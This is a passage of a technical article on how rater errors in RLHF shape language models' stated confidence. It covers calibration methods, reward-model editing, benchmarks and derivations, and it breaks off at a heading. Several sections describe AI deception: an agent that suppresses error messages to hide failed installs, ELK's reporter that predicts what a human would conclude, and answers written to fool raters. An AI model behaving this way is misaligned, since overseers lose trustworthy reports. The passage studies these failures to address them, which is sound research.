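r − average = 2s(r̂ − average)

Higher confidence therefore raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. If the average is 1, an answer worth 2 gets 3 at full confidence and 1 at zero. An answer worth 0 gets −1 at full confidence and 1 at zero.

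Neither method is a proper scoring rule, so in principle both teach a model to sort its answers into good and bad rather than to report a probability such as 70%. The PPO-C reward is linear in s, like the unsquared penalty discussed earlier, so a model maximises it by reporting 100% when it predicts an above-average answer and 0% otherwise. PPO-M has a similar fault. If answers of some kind are chosen 70% of the time, its loss is lowest when high confidence scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above low confidence. A model that maximises reward will then state high confidence on all answers of that kind.

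In practice they still helped. These are the results for Llama-3-8B answering directly.

| Training | Everyday knowledge: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

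PPO-C cut ECE on the everyday questions by almost three quarters without reducing accuracy. But AUROC barely changed there, and on TruthfulQA it fell below chance. Most of the improvement in ECE seems to come from the model stating lower confidence in all its answers, which doesn't help a user decide which ones to check.

A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on both measures. With Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.104 and AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.623. Some of the ECE improvement came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 0.212, but AUROC did not improve without the confidence scores.

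According to Leng and colleagues, an advantage of these methods is that they need only preferences, not correct answers. But they assume that the chosen answer deserves confidence and the rejected one doesn't. That is reasonable for sums and for capitals the rater knows. But if most raters chose the false reply about Nouadhibou, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer a confident version of it to a hesitant one. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality scores, which removes close calls but not mistakes that most raters share, because those produce clear gaps too.

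PPO-C has the same weakness, since r̂ is a prediction of approval. Both fixes bring stated confidence closer to approval, which makes it more accurate only where approval matches correctness.

### Editing the reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer reward models, including the top one on a standard ranking, still have the problem. They kept the answer the same and changed only the opening, from "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". This isolates the effect of hedging, which counting hedges in preference data can't do.

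All five reward models gave higher rewards to wrong answers stated plainly than to the same answers with a hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. A model trained against such a reward model can get a lower reward for hedging a right answer than for stating a wrong one firmly.

Their repair edits the reward model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading a text. They average the activations for many hedged answers, subtract the average for the same answers without hedges, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly stands for hedging. Then, for any new text with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

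h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the reward no longer depends on that direction at all. The edit needs little labelled data and no retraining. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

The edited reward models still scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions where they ranked the right answer first, but scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. So reward models contain some information about which of their own judgements are likely to be wrong, and the general penalty on hedges had been hiding it.

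Results for explicit confidence labels were less clear-cut. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and recorded which level earned the most reward. They then measured the correlation between that level and the answer's correctness.

| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
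| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two, the direction for confidence apparently also carried information about correctness. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, and would need questions with known answers to choose it well. Fein and colleagues tested mostly on such questions. They also didn't train a language model against the edited reward models, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would carry over to one.

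### Where current models stand

Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts a model has no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875.

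Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, came last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which is evidence against the idea that modern post-training always inflates confidence.

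The test provides only limited evidence about abstention. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini models almost never declined to answer and stated lower confidence instead. OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models declined more often, mainly on the book questions, and mostly because of copyright rather than uncertainty. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge.

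*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident whether the evidence was easy to find or buried. Its stated confidence was about 98% on nearly every question, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

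In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on problems well beyond what an ordinary rater could grade. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. Removing problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated left 87. The model gave these an average chance of 61.7%, but in almost three weeks of attempts it settled nine (10.3%), with proofs or counterexamples checked by computer. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

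Part of that gap comes from the design. A model that picks the most promising problems from a large set will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated, as people do when they choose their own projects. But this probably isn't enough to explain a sixfold error. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof.

The forecasts were far too high, but they were still useful for ranking problems by how likely the model was to settle them. AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. The RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues recalibrated by changing the temperature showed the same pattern.

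### Approval is one ingredient among several

Human raters are not the only cause of this. Even in 2023, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI used GPT-4's own grades as part of its reward, alongside human feedback. The model graded replies to risky requests against a written rubric, for example on whether a refusal was in the right style. Training on verifiable rewards has since become common, and in its usual form it also doesn't reward a model for admitting doubt.

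The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. Long reasoning is another possible cause, given its effect on the base models, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that it helped. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting.

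Separating these causes would require training several copies of one starting model, each with a different source of reward but otherwise in the same way. Leng and colleagues came close to this for stated confidence, but with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Only the large developers could run this experiment on the most widely used models, and they publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

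## What should a model report when its grader can be wrong?

A proper scoring rule applied to a rater's verdicts rewards a model for reporting the probability that the rater will approve its answer. The gap between that probability and the probability that the answer is right depends on the rater's two error rates, f for approving wrong answers and m for rejecting right ones. The derivation below does not come from a published paper.

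### A forecast of the verdict

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its probability of winning approval, a, is:

a = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term covers right answers that the rater accepts, and the second covers wrong answers accepted by mistake. If the Brier score compares the model's stated confidence q with the rater's verdict, the same algebra as before shows that the expected score is best when q = a. Every other proper scoring rule gives the same result.

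Take a question on which the model has an even chance of being right, and a rater who approves 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones:

a = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The model gets its best expected score by stating 65%. As a forecast of the verdict, that is perfectly calibrated. As a statement about the answer, it is 15 points too high. With the same rater, the best reports for other values of p are:

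| Chance of being right (p) | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report (a) | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 87.5% | 90% |

The gap between the two rows is a − p = f − p(f + m), which is positive when p is below f/(f + m), or 0.8 here, and negative above that. So the model overstates its confidence on hard questions and understates it on easy ones. A harsher rater lowers this threshold. If f were 0.1 and m were 0.4, the model would understate its confidence whenever it had more than a 20% chance of being right. Rater errors can therefore cause overconfidence or underconfidence, with lenient raters and hard questions leading to overconfidence.

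If f and m are the same for every answer and add up to less than one, a rises whenever p does. Ranking answers by the model's reports then gives the same order as ranking them by p, so AUROC is unchanged, and anyone who knew the two error rates could convert each report back into p.

All this assumes that the model has some p to report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this for the strongest models. It inferred a model's underlying estimate from many responses about the same case, then tested how well a single stated probability could stand in for that estimate. The single number retained over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance for the best models but was a much poorer summary for weak ones.

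### When "I don't know" pays

Now suppose the model doesn't state a probability and only chooses between answering and abstaining. Approval earns 1, rejection earns 0, and "I don't know" earns u. Answering pays when a is greater than u, which means:

p > (u − f)/(1 − f − m)

With a perfect grader, the threshold is u. Suppose u is 0.3 and m is 0.1. If the rater approves only 10% of wrong answers, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, which is close to the 30% threshold with a perfect grader. The model therefore still abstains when it has little idea of the answer.

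If the rater approves 40% of wrong answers, the threshold is below zero. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0.4 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.3, so the model should always name a city, even one it has just invented. More generally, as long as f is below 1 − m, an answer's chance of approval never falls below f. So if f is at least u, the model never gains by abstaining, however little it knows.

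A developer can bring abstention back by paying more for it. To make the model abstain whenever its chance of being right is below some level t, the developer should set:

u = f + t(1 − f − m)

For t = 50% and the lenient rater, u is 0.65. On a subject where raters are more alert, with f and m both 0.1, the same u makes the model abstain unless it is at least 69% likely to be right. If u is above 1 − m, the model should abstain even when it is certain. When OpenAI asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, it in effect raised u, and raising it too far could explain InstructGPT's needless hedging.

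### Correcting for the rater

If the developer knows f and m, the correction is simple:

p = (a − f)/(1 − f − m)

In the first example, this gives (0.65 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.5, the correct value. But if the developer believes that the rater approves only 20% of wrong answers when the true figure is 40%, the formula gives 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. The developer's guess is plausible and moves the estimate in the right direction, but it removes almost none of the error.

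The denominator, 1 − f − m, is the gap between the rater's approval rates for right and wrong answers. Dividing by it magnifies any mistake in a. For the undergraduates who judged competition maths answers in Zhu and colleagues' study, the gap was 0.67, so mistakes would grow by about half. With a gap of 0.1, they would grow tenfold.

The number of ratings needed grows even faster. Suppose half of a large batch of answers are right, and a developer who knows both error rates wants to estimate that share from approvals alone, with a standard error of five percentage points. If m = 0.1, the developer needs about 360 ratings when f = 0.4 and about 5,100 when f = 0.8.

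When f equals 1 − m, the rater approves right and wrong answers equally often, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. For example, if the rater approves 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a is 0.7 whatever p is. More ratings don't help, because approval carries no information about p. A model trained with a proper scoring rule on these verdicts would learn to report 70% on every such question, whether it had solved the problem or guessed.

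Beyond that point, raters approve wrong answers more often than right ones, as they might on questions about common misconceptions. Approval is then informative again, but as evidence that an answer is wrong. The formula still works, with a negative denominator, but the developer would have to know that the raters were worse than chance on those questions.

### The error rates depend on the answer

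So far we have treated f as fixed for each rater, but in practice it varies with the question. A rater may catch nearly every wrong sum but very few wrong readings of a contract. This variation does more damage than a constant error rate because it can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right on a question where f and m are both 0.1, and 30% likely to be right on a question where f is 0.5 and m is 0.1. The chances of approval are 58% and 62%, respectively. The model's best report is therefore higher for the answer that is less likely to be right, and no single adjustment to all its reports can fix both.

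The chance of approval also depends on how the answer is written, which the model controls. Suppose a polished style raises f, the chance that a rater approves a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves m, the chance that a rater rejects a right one, unchanged. If the answer has probability p of being right, that style raises the chance of approval by 0.3 × (1 − p). This is 3 percentage points for an answer that is 90% likely to be right and 24 points for one that is 20% likely to be right. The incentive to write misleadingly is therefore strongest when the answer is most likely to be wrong. Writing that lowers m by helping raters recognise right answers raises approval most when p is high.

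Reward models can introduce such effects even when raters are careful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on comparisons has trouble learning to judge whether a maths answer is correct, because that requires working through the symbols, so it relies on features such as how detailed the solution is. If better solutions in the training data tend to be more detailed, the reward model can reward detail everywhere, even in nonsense.

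A rater's score also depends on what the rater can see. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people watched 257 video clips of simulated robots and rated how well they had completed their tasks. On a set of tasks in which a robot arm assists a person, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but at that camera distance raters often couldn't see whether the tool had touched its target. On a second set of tasks, with humanoid robots, they gave lower scores than the benchmark, because it rewarded upright forward movement that they didn't regard as walking. The raters may well have been right about the humanoids. The robot arm case is more worrying because the raters were missing the evidence that decided success.

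### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in this situation. In its model, an agent takes a series of steps, and the full series has some true value. The rater sees only part of the series, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about what might have happened. The rater then compares two logs by the average value of the possibilities behind each, and the choice between them is random in the same way as in the Bradley-Terry model.

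A standard reward model doesn't account for any of this and treats the comparisons as judgments of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and if a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater, RLHF selects the behaviour with the highest *apparent* value. Apparent value is the average value the rater would assign after seeing the log. It corresponds to *a* in the earlier derivation, and true value to *p*.

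The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. The agent gets a reward of 1 for installing the drivers. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it receives a further penalty, set to 1 here.

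The table assumes that CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the rater than admitting it.

| After installing the drivers, the agent... | True average value | Apparent average value |
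|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and suppresses any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third option. Honest logging looks better only to a rater suspicious enough to think it more than 5/6 (about 83%) likely that a silent log hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this task, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

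An agent shows deceptive inflation when it makes the rater overestimate its behaviour more than they would overestimate the truly best behaviour, and looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and suppose the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, and the rater estimates that correctly. RLHF then selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because the full log shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent gives up true value so that the rater underestimates its work less. In a milder example, a successful installation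 of NumPy, a Python library, normally leaves no message, so an agent with a distrustful rater learns to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read.

Their Theorem 4.5 states that these are the only two ways to fail. If the behaviour that RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal behaviour is not one that RLHF would select, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof is short. For any behaviour:

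Apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

The selected behaviour has a higher apparent value than the truly optimal one, but a lower true value. The grader's overestimation minus its underestimation must therefore be larger for the selected behaviour. Either the grader overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The same result applies to DPO, since it learns from the same comparisons.

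Stated confidence can mislead a rater in fairly similar ways. When a model guesses about Nouadhibou but states the answer firmly, it is like suppressing the error message, because it removes the evidence that would have lowered the rater's opinion. When a model adds a page of working to a correct answer only to reassure a doubtful rater, it is like producing the long log.

The gap between apparent and true value disappears on average if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. A rater who knew that this agent always suppressed errors, for example, would not treat a silent log as evidence that no errors occurred. Ordinary raters fall far short of this standard.

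### What comparisons leave undetermined

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF uses the wrong model of the rater. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer could learn with complete knowledge of the rater's beliefs and unlimited comparisons, which corresponds to knowing f and m exactly.

Lang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.2 that even then, comparisons may not reveal what the rater values. Comparisons reveal only the average value the rater gives to each possible observation. If two value functions have averages that differ only by the same constant for every observation, they lead to identical choices, so no number of choices can distinguish them. They call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Formally, it is the set of changes to the value function that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation and that some assignment of rewards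 to states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The true value is 11 in both cases. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, values of 111 with error messages off and −89 with them on would fit the rater's choices just as well. An agent trained on those values would strongly prefer to switch off error messages. A learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily choose these values, but the data can't rule them out.

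In the NumPy example, however, the ambiguity is zero, so a developer with the right model of the rater could recover the true values. The ambiguity is also zero when the rater's view is noisy but no information is missing on average, provided the rater updates their beliefs correctly and rules nothing out in advance. Theorem 5.4 shows that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The bound on these errors includes a multiplier that grows as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous, much as dividing by 1 − f − m magnifies mistakes when 1 − f − m is small.

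Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four, while RLHF that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the best action in three. Ambiguity remained in the failed case and in one of the successes, which they therefore attributed to luck. The experiment shows that the idea can work when the rater's beliefs are available as a small table of probabilities. Nobody has such a table for real raters, who don't hold beliefs about every state of a computer.

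### Reporting the truth or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the same problem without assuming any particular scoring rule. Its main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI runs the building's machinery by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carrying out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera and produce footage that looks equally good.

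To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent that a fake is on the pedestal. The developers want this information, so they add a component called the reporter, which reads the AI's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

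Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the AI represents about the world into human terms, so it reports on what we called the answer above. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, which is the verdict. If the human labels are all correct, both reporters do equally well in training and differ only later, when the AI finds a trick that people can't see. If the labels contain even one systematic mistake, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces the mistake.

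Several obvious fixes fail in the worst case. Developers could ask someone to devise tricks that would fool other people, then label the results truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. Giving people AI assistants makes them harder to fool, but the reporter can then imitate the assisted people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to change the training objective to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a reporter that imitates a human says "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when it only looks safe. But a bad reporter can vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations that would fit the footage.

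Christiano and colleagues were more optimistic about mistakes in the labels, and suggested penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than an alternative. This could filter out many doubtful labels for yes-or-no answers, but they admit that it works less well for probabilities. Even if the diamond is still in the room, that single outcome rarely settles whether a forecast of 10% was clearly worse than one of 90%. To address this, they suggest having the model generate many definite scenarios instead of a single probability. Calibration depends on small differences between many uncertain answers, so a filter that only catches clear mistakes is a poor fit for it.

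Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their setting, an evaluator grades the answers of an agent capable enough to find the highest-scoring behaviour under every condition. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every agent this capable then gives the answer the evaluator would accept. Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts what the evaluator would accept.

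The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that dishonest behaviour remains possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias might favour honest ones. The theorems also don't rule out methods that examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. The first theorem is harder to avoid, since human mistakes on difficult questions are often predictable. For example, long, fluent wrong answers fool people more often than short, clumsy ones.

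Friedl and colleagues distinguish these predictable mistakes from noise, and say that if mistakes are only noise, the agent may still have an incentive to be honest. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely to be true. They are right under that definition, because if f and m are constant and add up to less than one, the answer with the highest p also has the highest chance of approval. But random mistakes by raters can still make a model's stated confidence wrong, even when its answers are honest in this sense. In the first example, the rater's mistakes followed no pattern that the model could exploit, yet its best report for an even chance was 65%.

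*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives an example of misalignment in which an AI confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. The paper's main remedy is to use AI to improve the oversight.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another solution. During training, the developer varies the quality of the oversight and tells the model how good it is. After training, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. This might work because a model that had learned how a changes as f and m shrink could continue the pattern to f = m = 0, where a equals p. But the training data contain no ideal evaluator, so they don't force the model to continue the pattern correctly. It could learn only to imitate the best evaluator it had seen.

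### Modelling the rater

A less ambitious approach is to keep the usual training and estimate how far to trust each verdict. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w, the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. If d is the true difference in score between two answers, the chance that the rater picks the first is:

wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d)

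Suppose a perfectly reliable rater would pick the first answer 90% of the time. With w = 0.75, the chance that the recorded choice is the first answer falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. A developer who sees 70% and knows w can work backwards to 90%. This is the earlier correction with f and m both equal to 1 − w, and it also fails at w = 0.5, where the comparison has no effect on training. Below 0.5, the method treats the recorded choice as evidence for the opposite one.

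The difficulty is finding w. Several methods estimate both w and the scores from the comparisons. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* does this for crowdworkers who lack the knowledge for a task or click at random to earn more. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes methods that can also detect people who consistently give reversed answers.

These methods need an assumption that the data can't supply. Replacing every w in the formula with 1 − w and every d with −d leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't show whether most raters are right or most are wrong and every score should be reversed. The usual choice is to assume that most raters are right. That is sensible when the problem is a minority of spammers, but it doesn't help when most people share a misconception.

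*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) explicitly relies on consensus among raters. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the model on the adjusted labels, aiming to recover the preference the raters collectively hold. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, similarly treat disagreement between raters as a sign that feedback is unreliable.

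Disagreement is useful evidence when raters make different mistakes. But if eight out of ten raters wrongly choose Nouadhibou, these methods will tend to treat the other two as mistaken. A geography teacher who agrees with everyone on easy questions may have a high overall reliability score and still be outvoted on this one. Unanimous mistakes are worse because they look like the most reliable labels in the dataset.

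In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) observe that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. They trace much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer. Their method adjusts the Bradley-Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is expected to match what the rater really wants, given the rater's knowledge and judgement. If a rater knows no tax law, their choice between two essays on the subject would then influence the reward model less than their choice between two jokes.

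They tested it where raters were likely to be unreliable, and the resulting preference models rewarded factuality more than those from existing methods did. This is encouraging because the method addresses the variation in f between questions, which a single score for each rater misses. But a model can reward factuality more and still fail to recognise which answers are factual. When bad verdicts get less weight, the reward model has to generalise from verdicts on other questions, and if nobody can judge a subject, there are no good verdicts on it to give more weight to.

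Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, continue the work on partial observation. They propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour and using that model to interpret their feedback. Since nobody can specify those beliefs exactly, they look for a weaker requirement than exactness that would still make the model usable, and suggest building it from the internal representations of existing AI models. The proposal is preliminary, and they too find cases where ambiguity remains.

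The most direct way to estimate f and m is to slip questions with known answers into the raters' queue and count their mistakes. This avoids assuming that the majority is right. But the estimates apply only to those questions and to how the model wrote its answers at the time, and training on the same raters' approval then changes how it writes.

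## How does training enlarge a small rater error?

Raters mark hedged answers down only slightly, but a model trained on their approval can end up hardly hedging at all. The raters' error must first get into the reward model, and that depends largely on whether raters share it. Much of the error's growth can then happen in the last stage of RLHF, which multiplies an answer's odds by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

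### Random errors and shared errors

Raters' random guesses and careless clicks shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers but don't reverse it. They don't favour any particular kind of answer, so over many labels they don't create new reward gaps.

Errors that raters share create preferences where there were none. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if stressful working conditions pushed raters towards warm, validating replies. Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters in that state, who are 15 points more likely than usual to choose such a reply. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, a gap of 0.12 in log-odds. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure this gap more precisely but not remove it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that stress affects preference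 data in this way. But the same arithmetic applies to any habit that raters share, and Zhou and colleagues also counted a 53–47 split against hedged texts.

Developers can't find a bias that all raters share by comparing raters with each other. *BA-DPO* (2026) shows that labels determine raters' biases only up to a common offset. If one rater likes confident wording more than another does, the difference shows up in the labels. But if every rater adds 0.1 to an answer's score for confident wording, the labels look exactly as they would if confident wording deserved the extra 0.1.

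Reward models still perform fairly well when many of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on a standard test when a quarter of its training labels were random and 0.722 when three quarters were. The score fell close to chance (0.532, where chance is 0.5) only when all the labels were random.

Label errors can damage a reward model more than its accuracy shows. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset with some of its labels reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest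 30% left it largely intact. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that raters disagree more about ambiguous or complex prompts, so real errors probably cluster on close pairs.

With half the labels reversed, the data held no information about quality, but the rewards correlated more strongly with answer length than before (0.39, up from 0.16). When Wu used such a reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the scores it gave its picks kept rising with the number of candidates. A reward model trained on the clean labels rated those picks no higher than randomly chosen answers.

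### How the last stage reweights answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the reward gaps affect the model in the last stage of training. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the RLHF objective given earlier, β was the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira et al. write that weight as 1/β, so their β, used from here on, increases with the strength of the optimisation.

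If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of each answer becomes:

New probability = starting probability × exp(βr) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Now let g be any bounded measure of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the average of g equals the starting model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives their Theorem 1:

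Change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let s be the share of the starting model's answers that show it. Let W₁ be the average weight exp(βr) of those answers and W₀ the average weight of the rest. The theorem then becomes:

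Change in share = s(1 − s)(W₁ − W₀) ÷ Z

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when W₁ is larger than W₀. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always does the same thing. In one of the paper's questions, for example, a model that is already sure muscle cannot turn into fat produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

When β is small, exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so the average rewards are enough to predict which kind of answer becomes more common. A few very high-scoring answers can outweigh those averages when β is large. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 2. Agreement has a much higher average reward, so training with a small β makes it more common. Once β passes about 4.6, the rare high-scoring corrections make W₀ large enough that agreement falls below its starting share.

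A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer:

Change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, an answer at the 95th percentile has a weight of about 7.4, and one at the median about 0.0005. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny but consistent reward gap can have a large effect.

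### Which rater habits produce a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure labeller bias on those pairs. If P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing answer, then:

B = average of log(P ÷ (1 − P)) over such pairs

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the gap in average reward (Theorem 4). If the choices don't follow that model, a positive B still guarantees a positive gap if B is large enough compared with the reward model's fitting error (Theorem 5).

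B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, but the answers that almost always lose pull B down to about −0.09. The same holds for hedges, so how often they win is only a rough guide to the reward gap.

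Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when users rate answers to their own questions, as with a thumbs-up button in a chat product. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

### Measuring the gap

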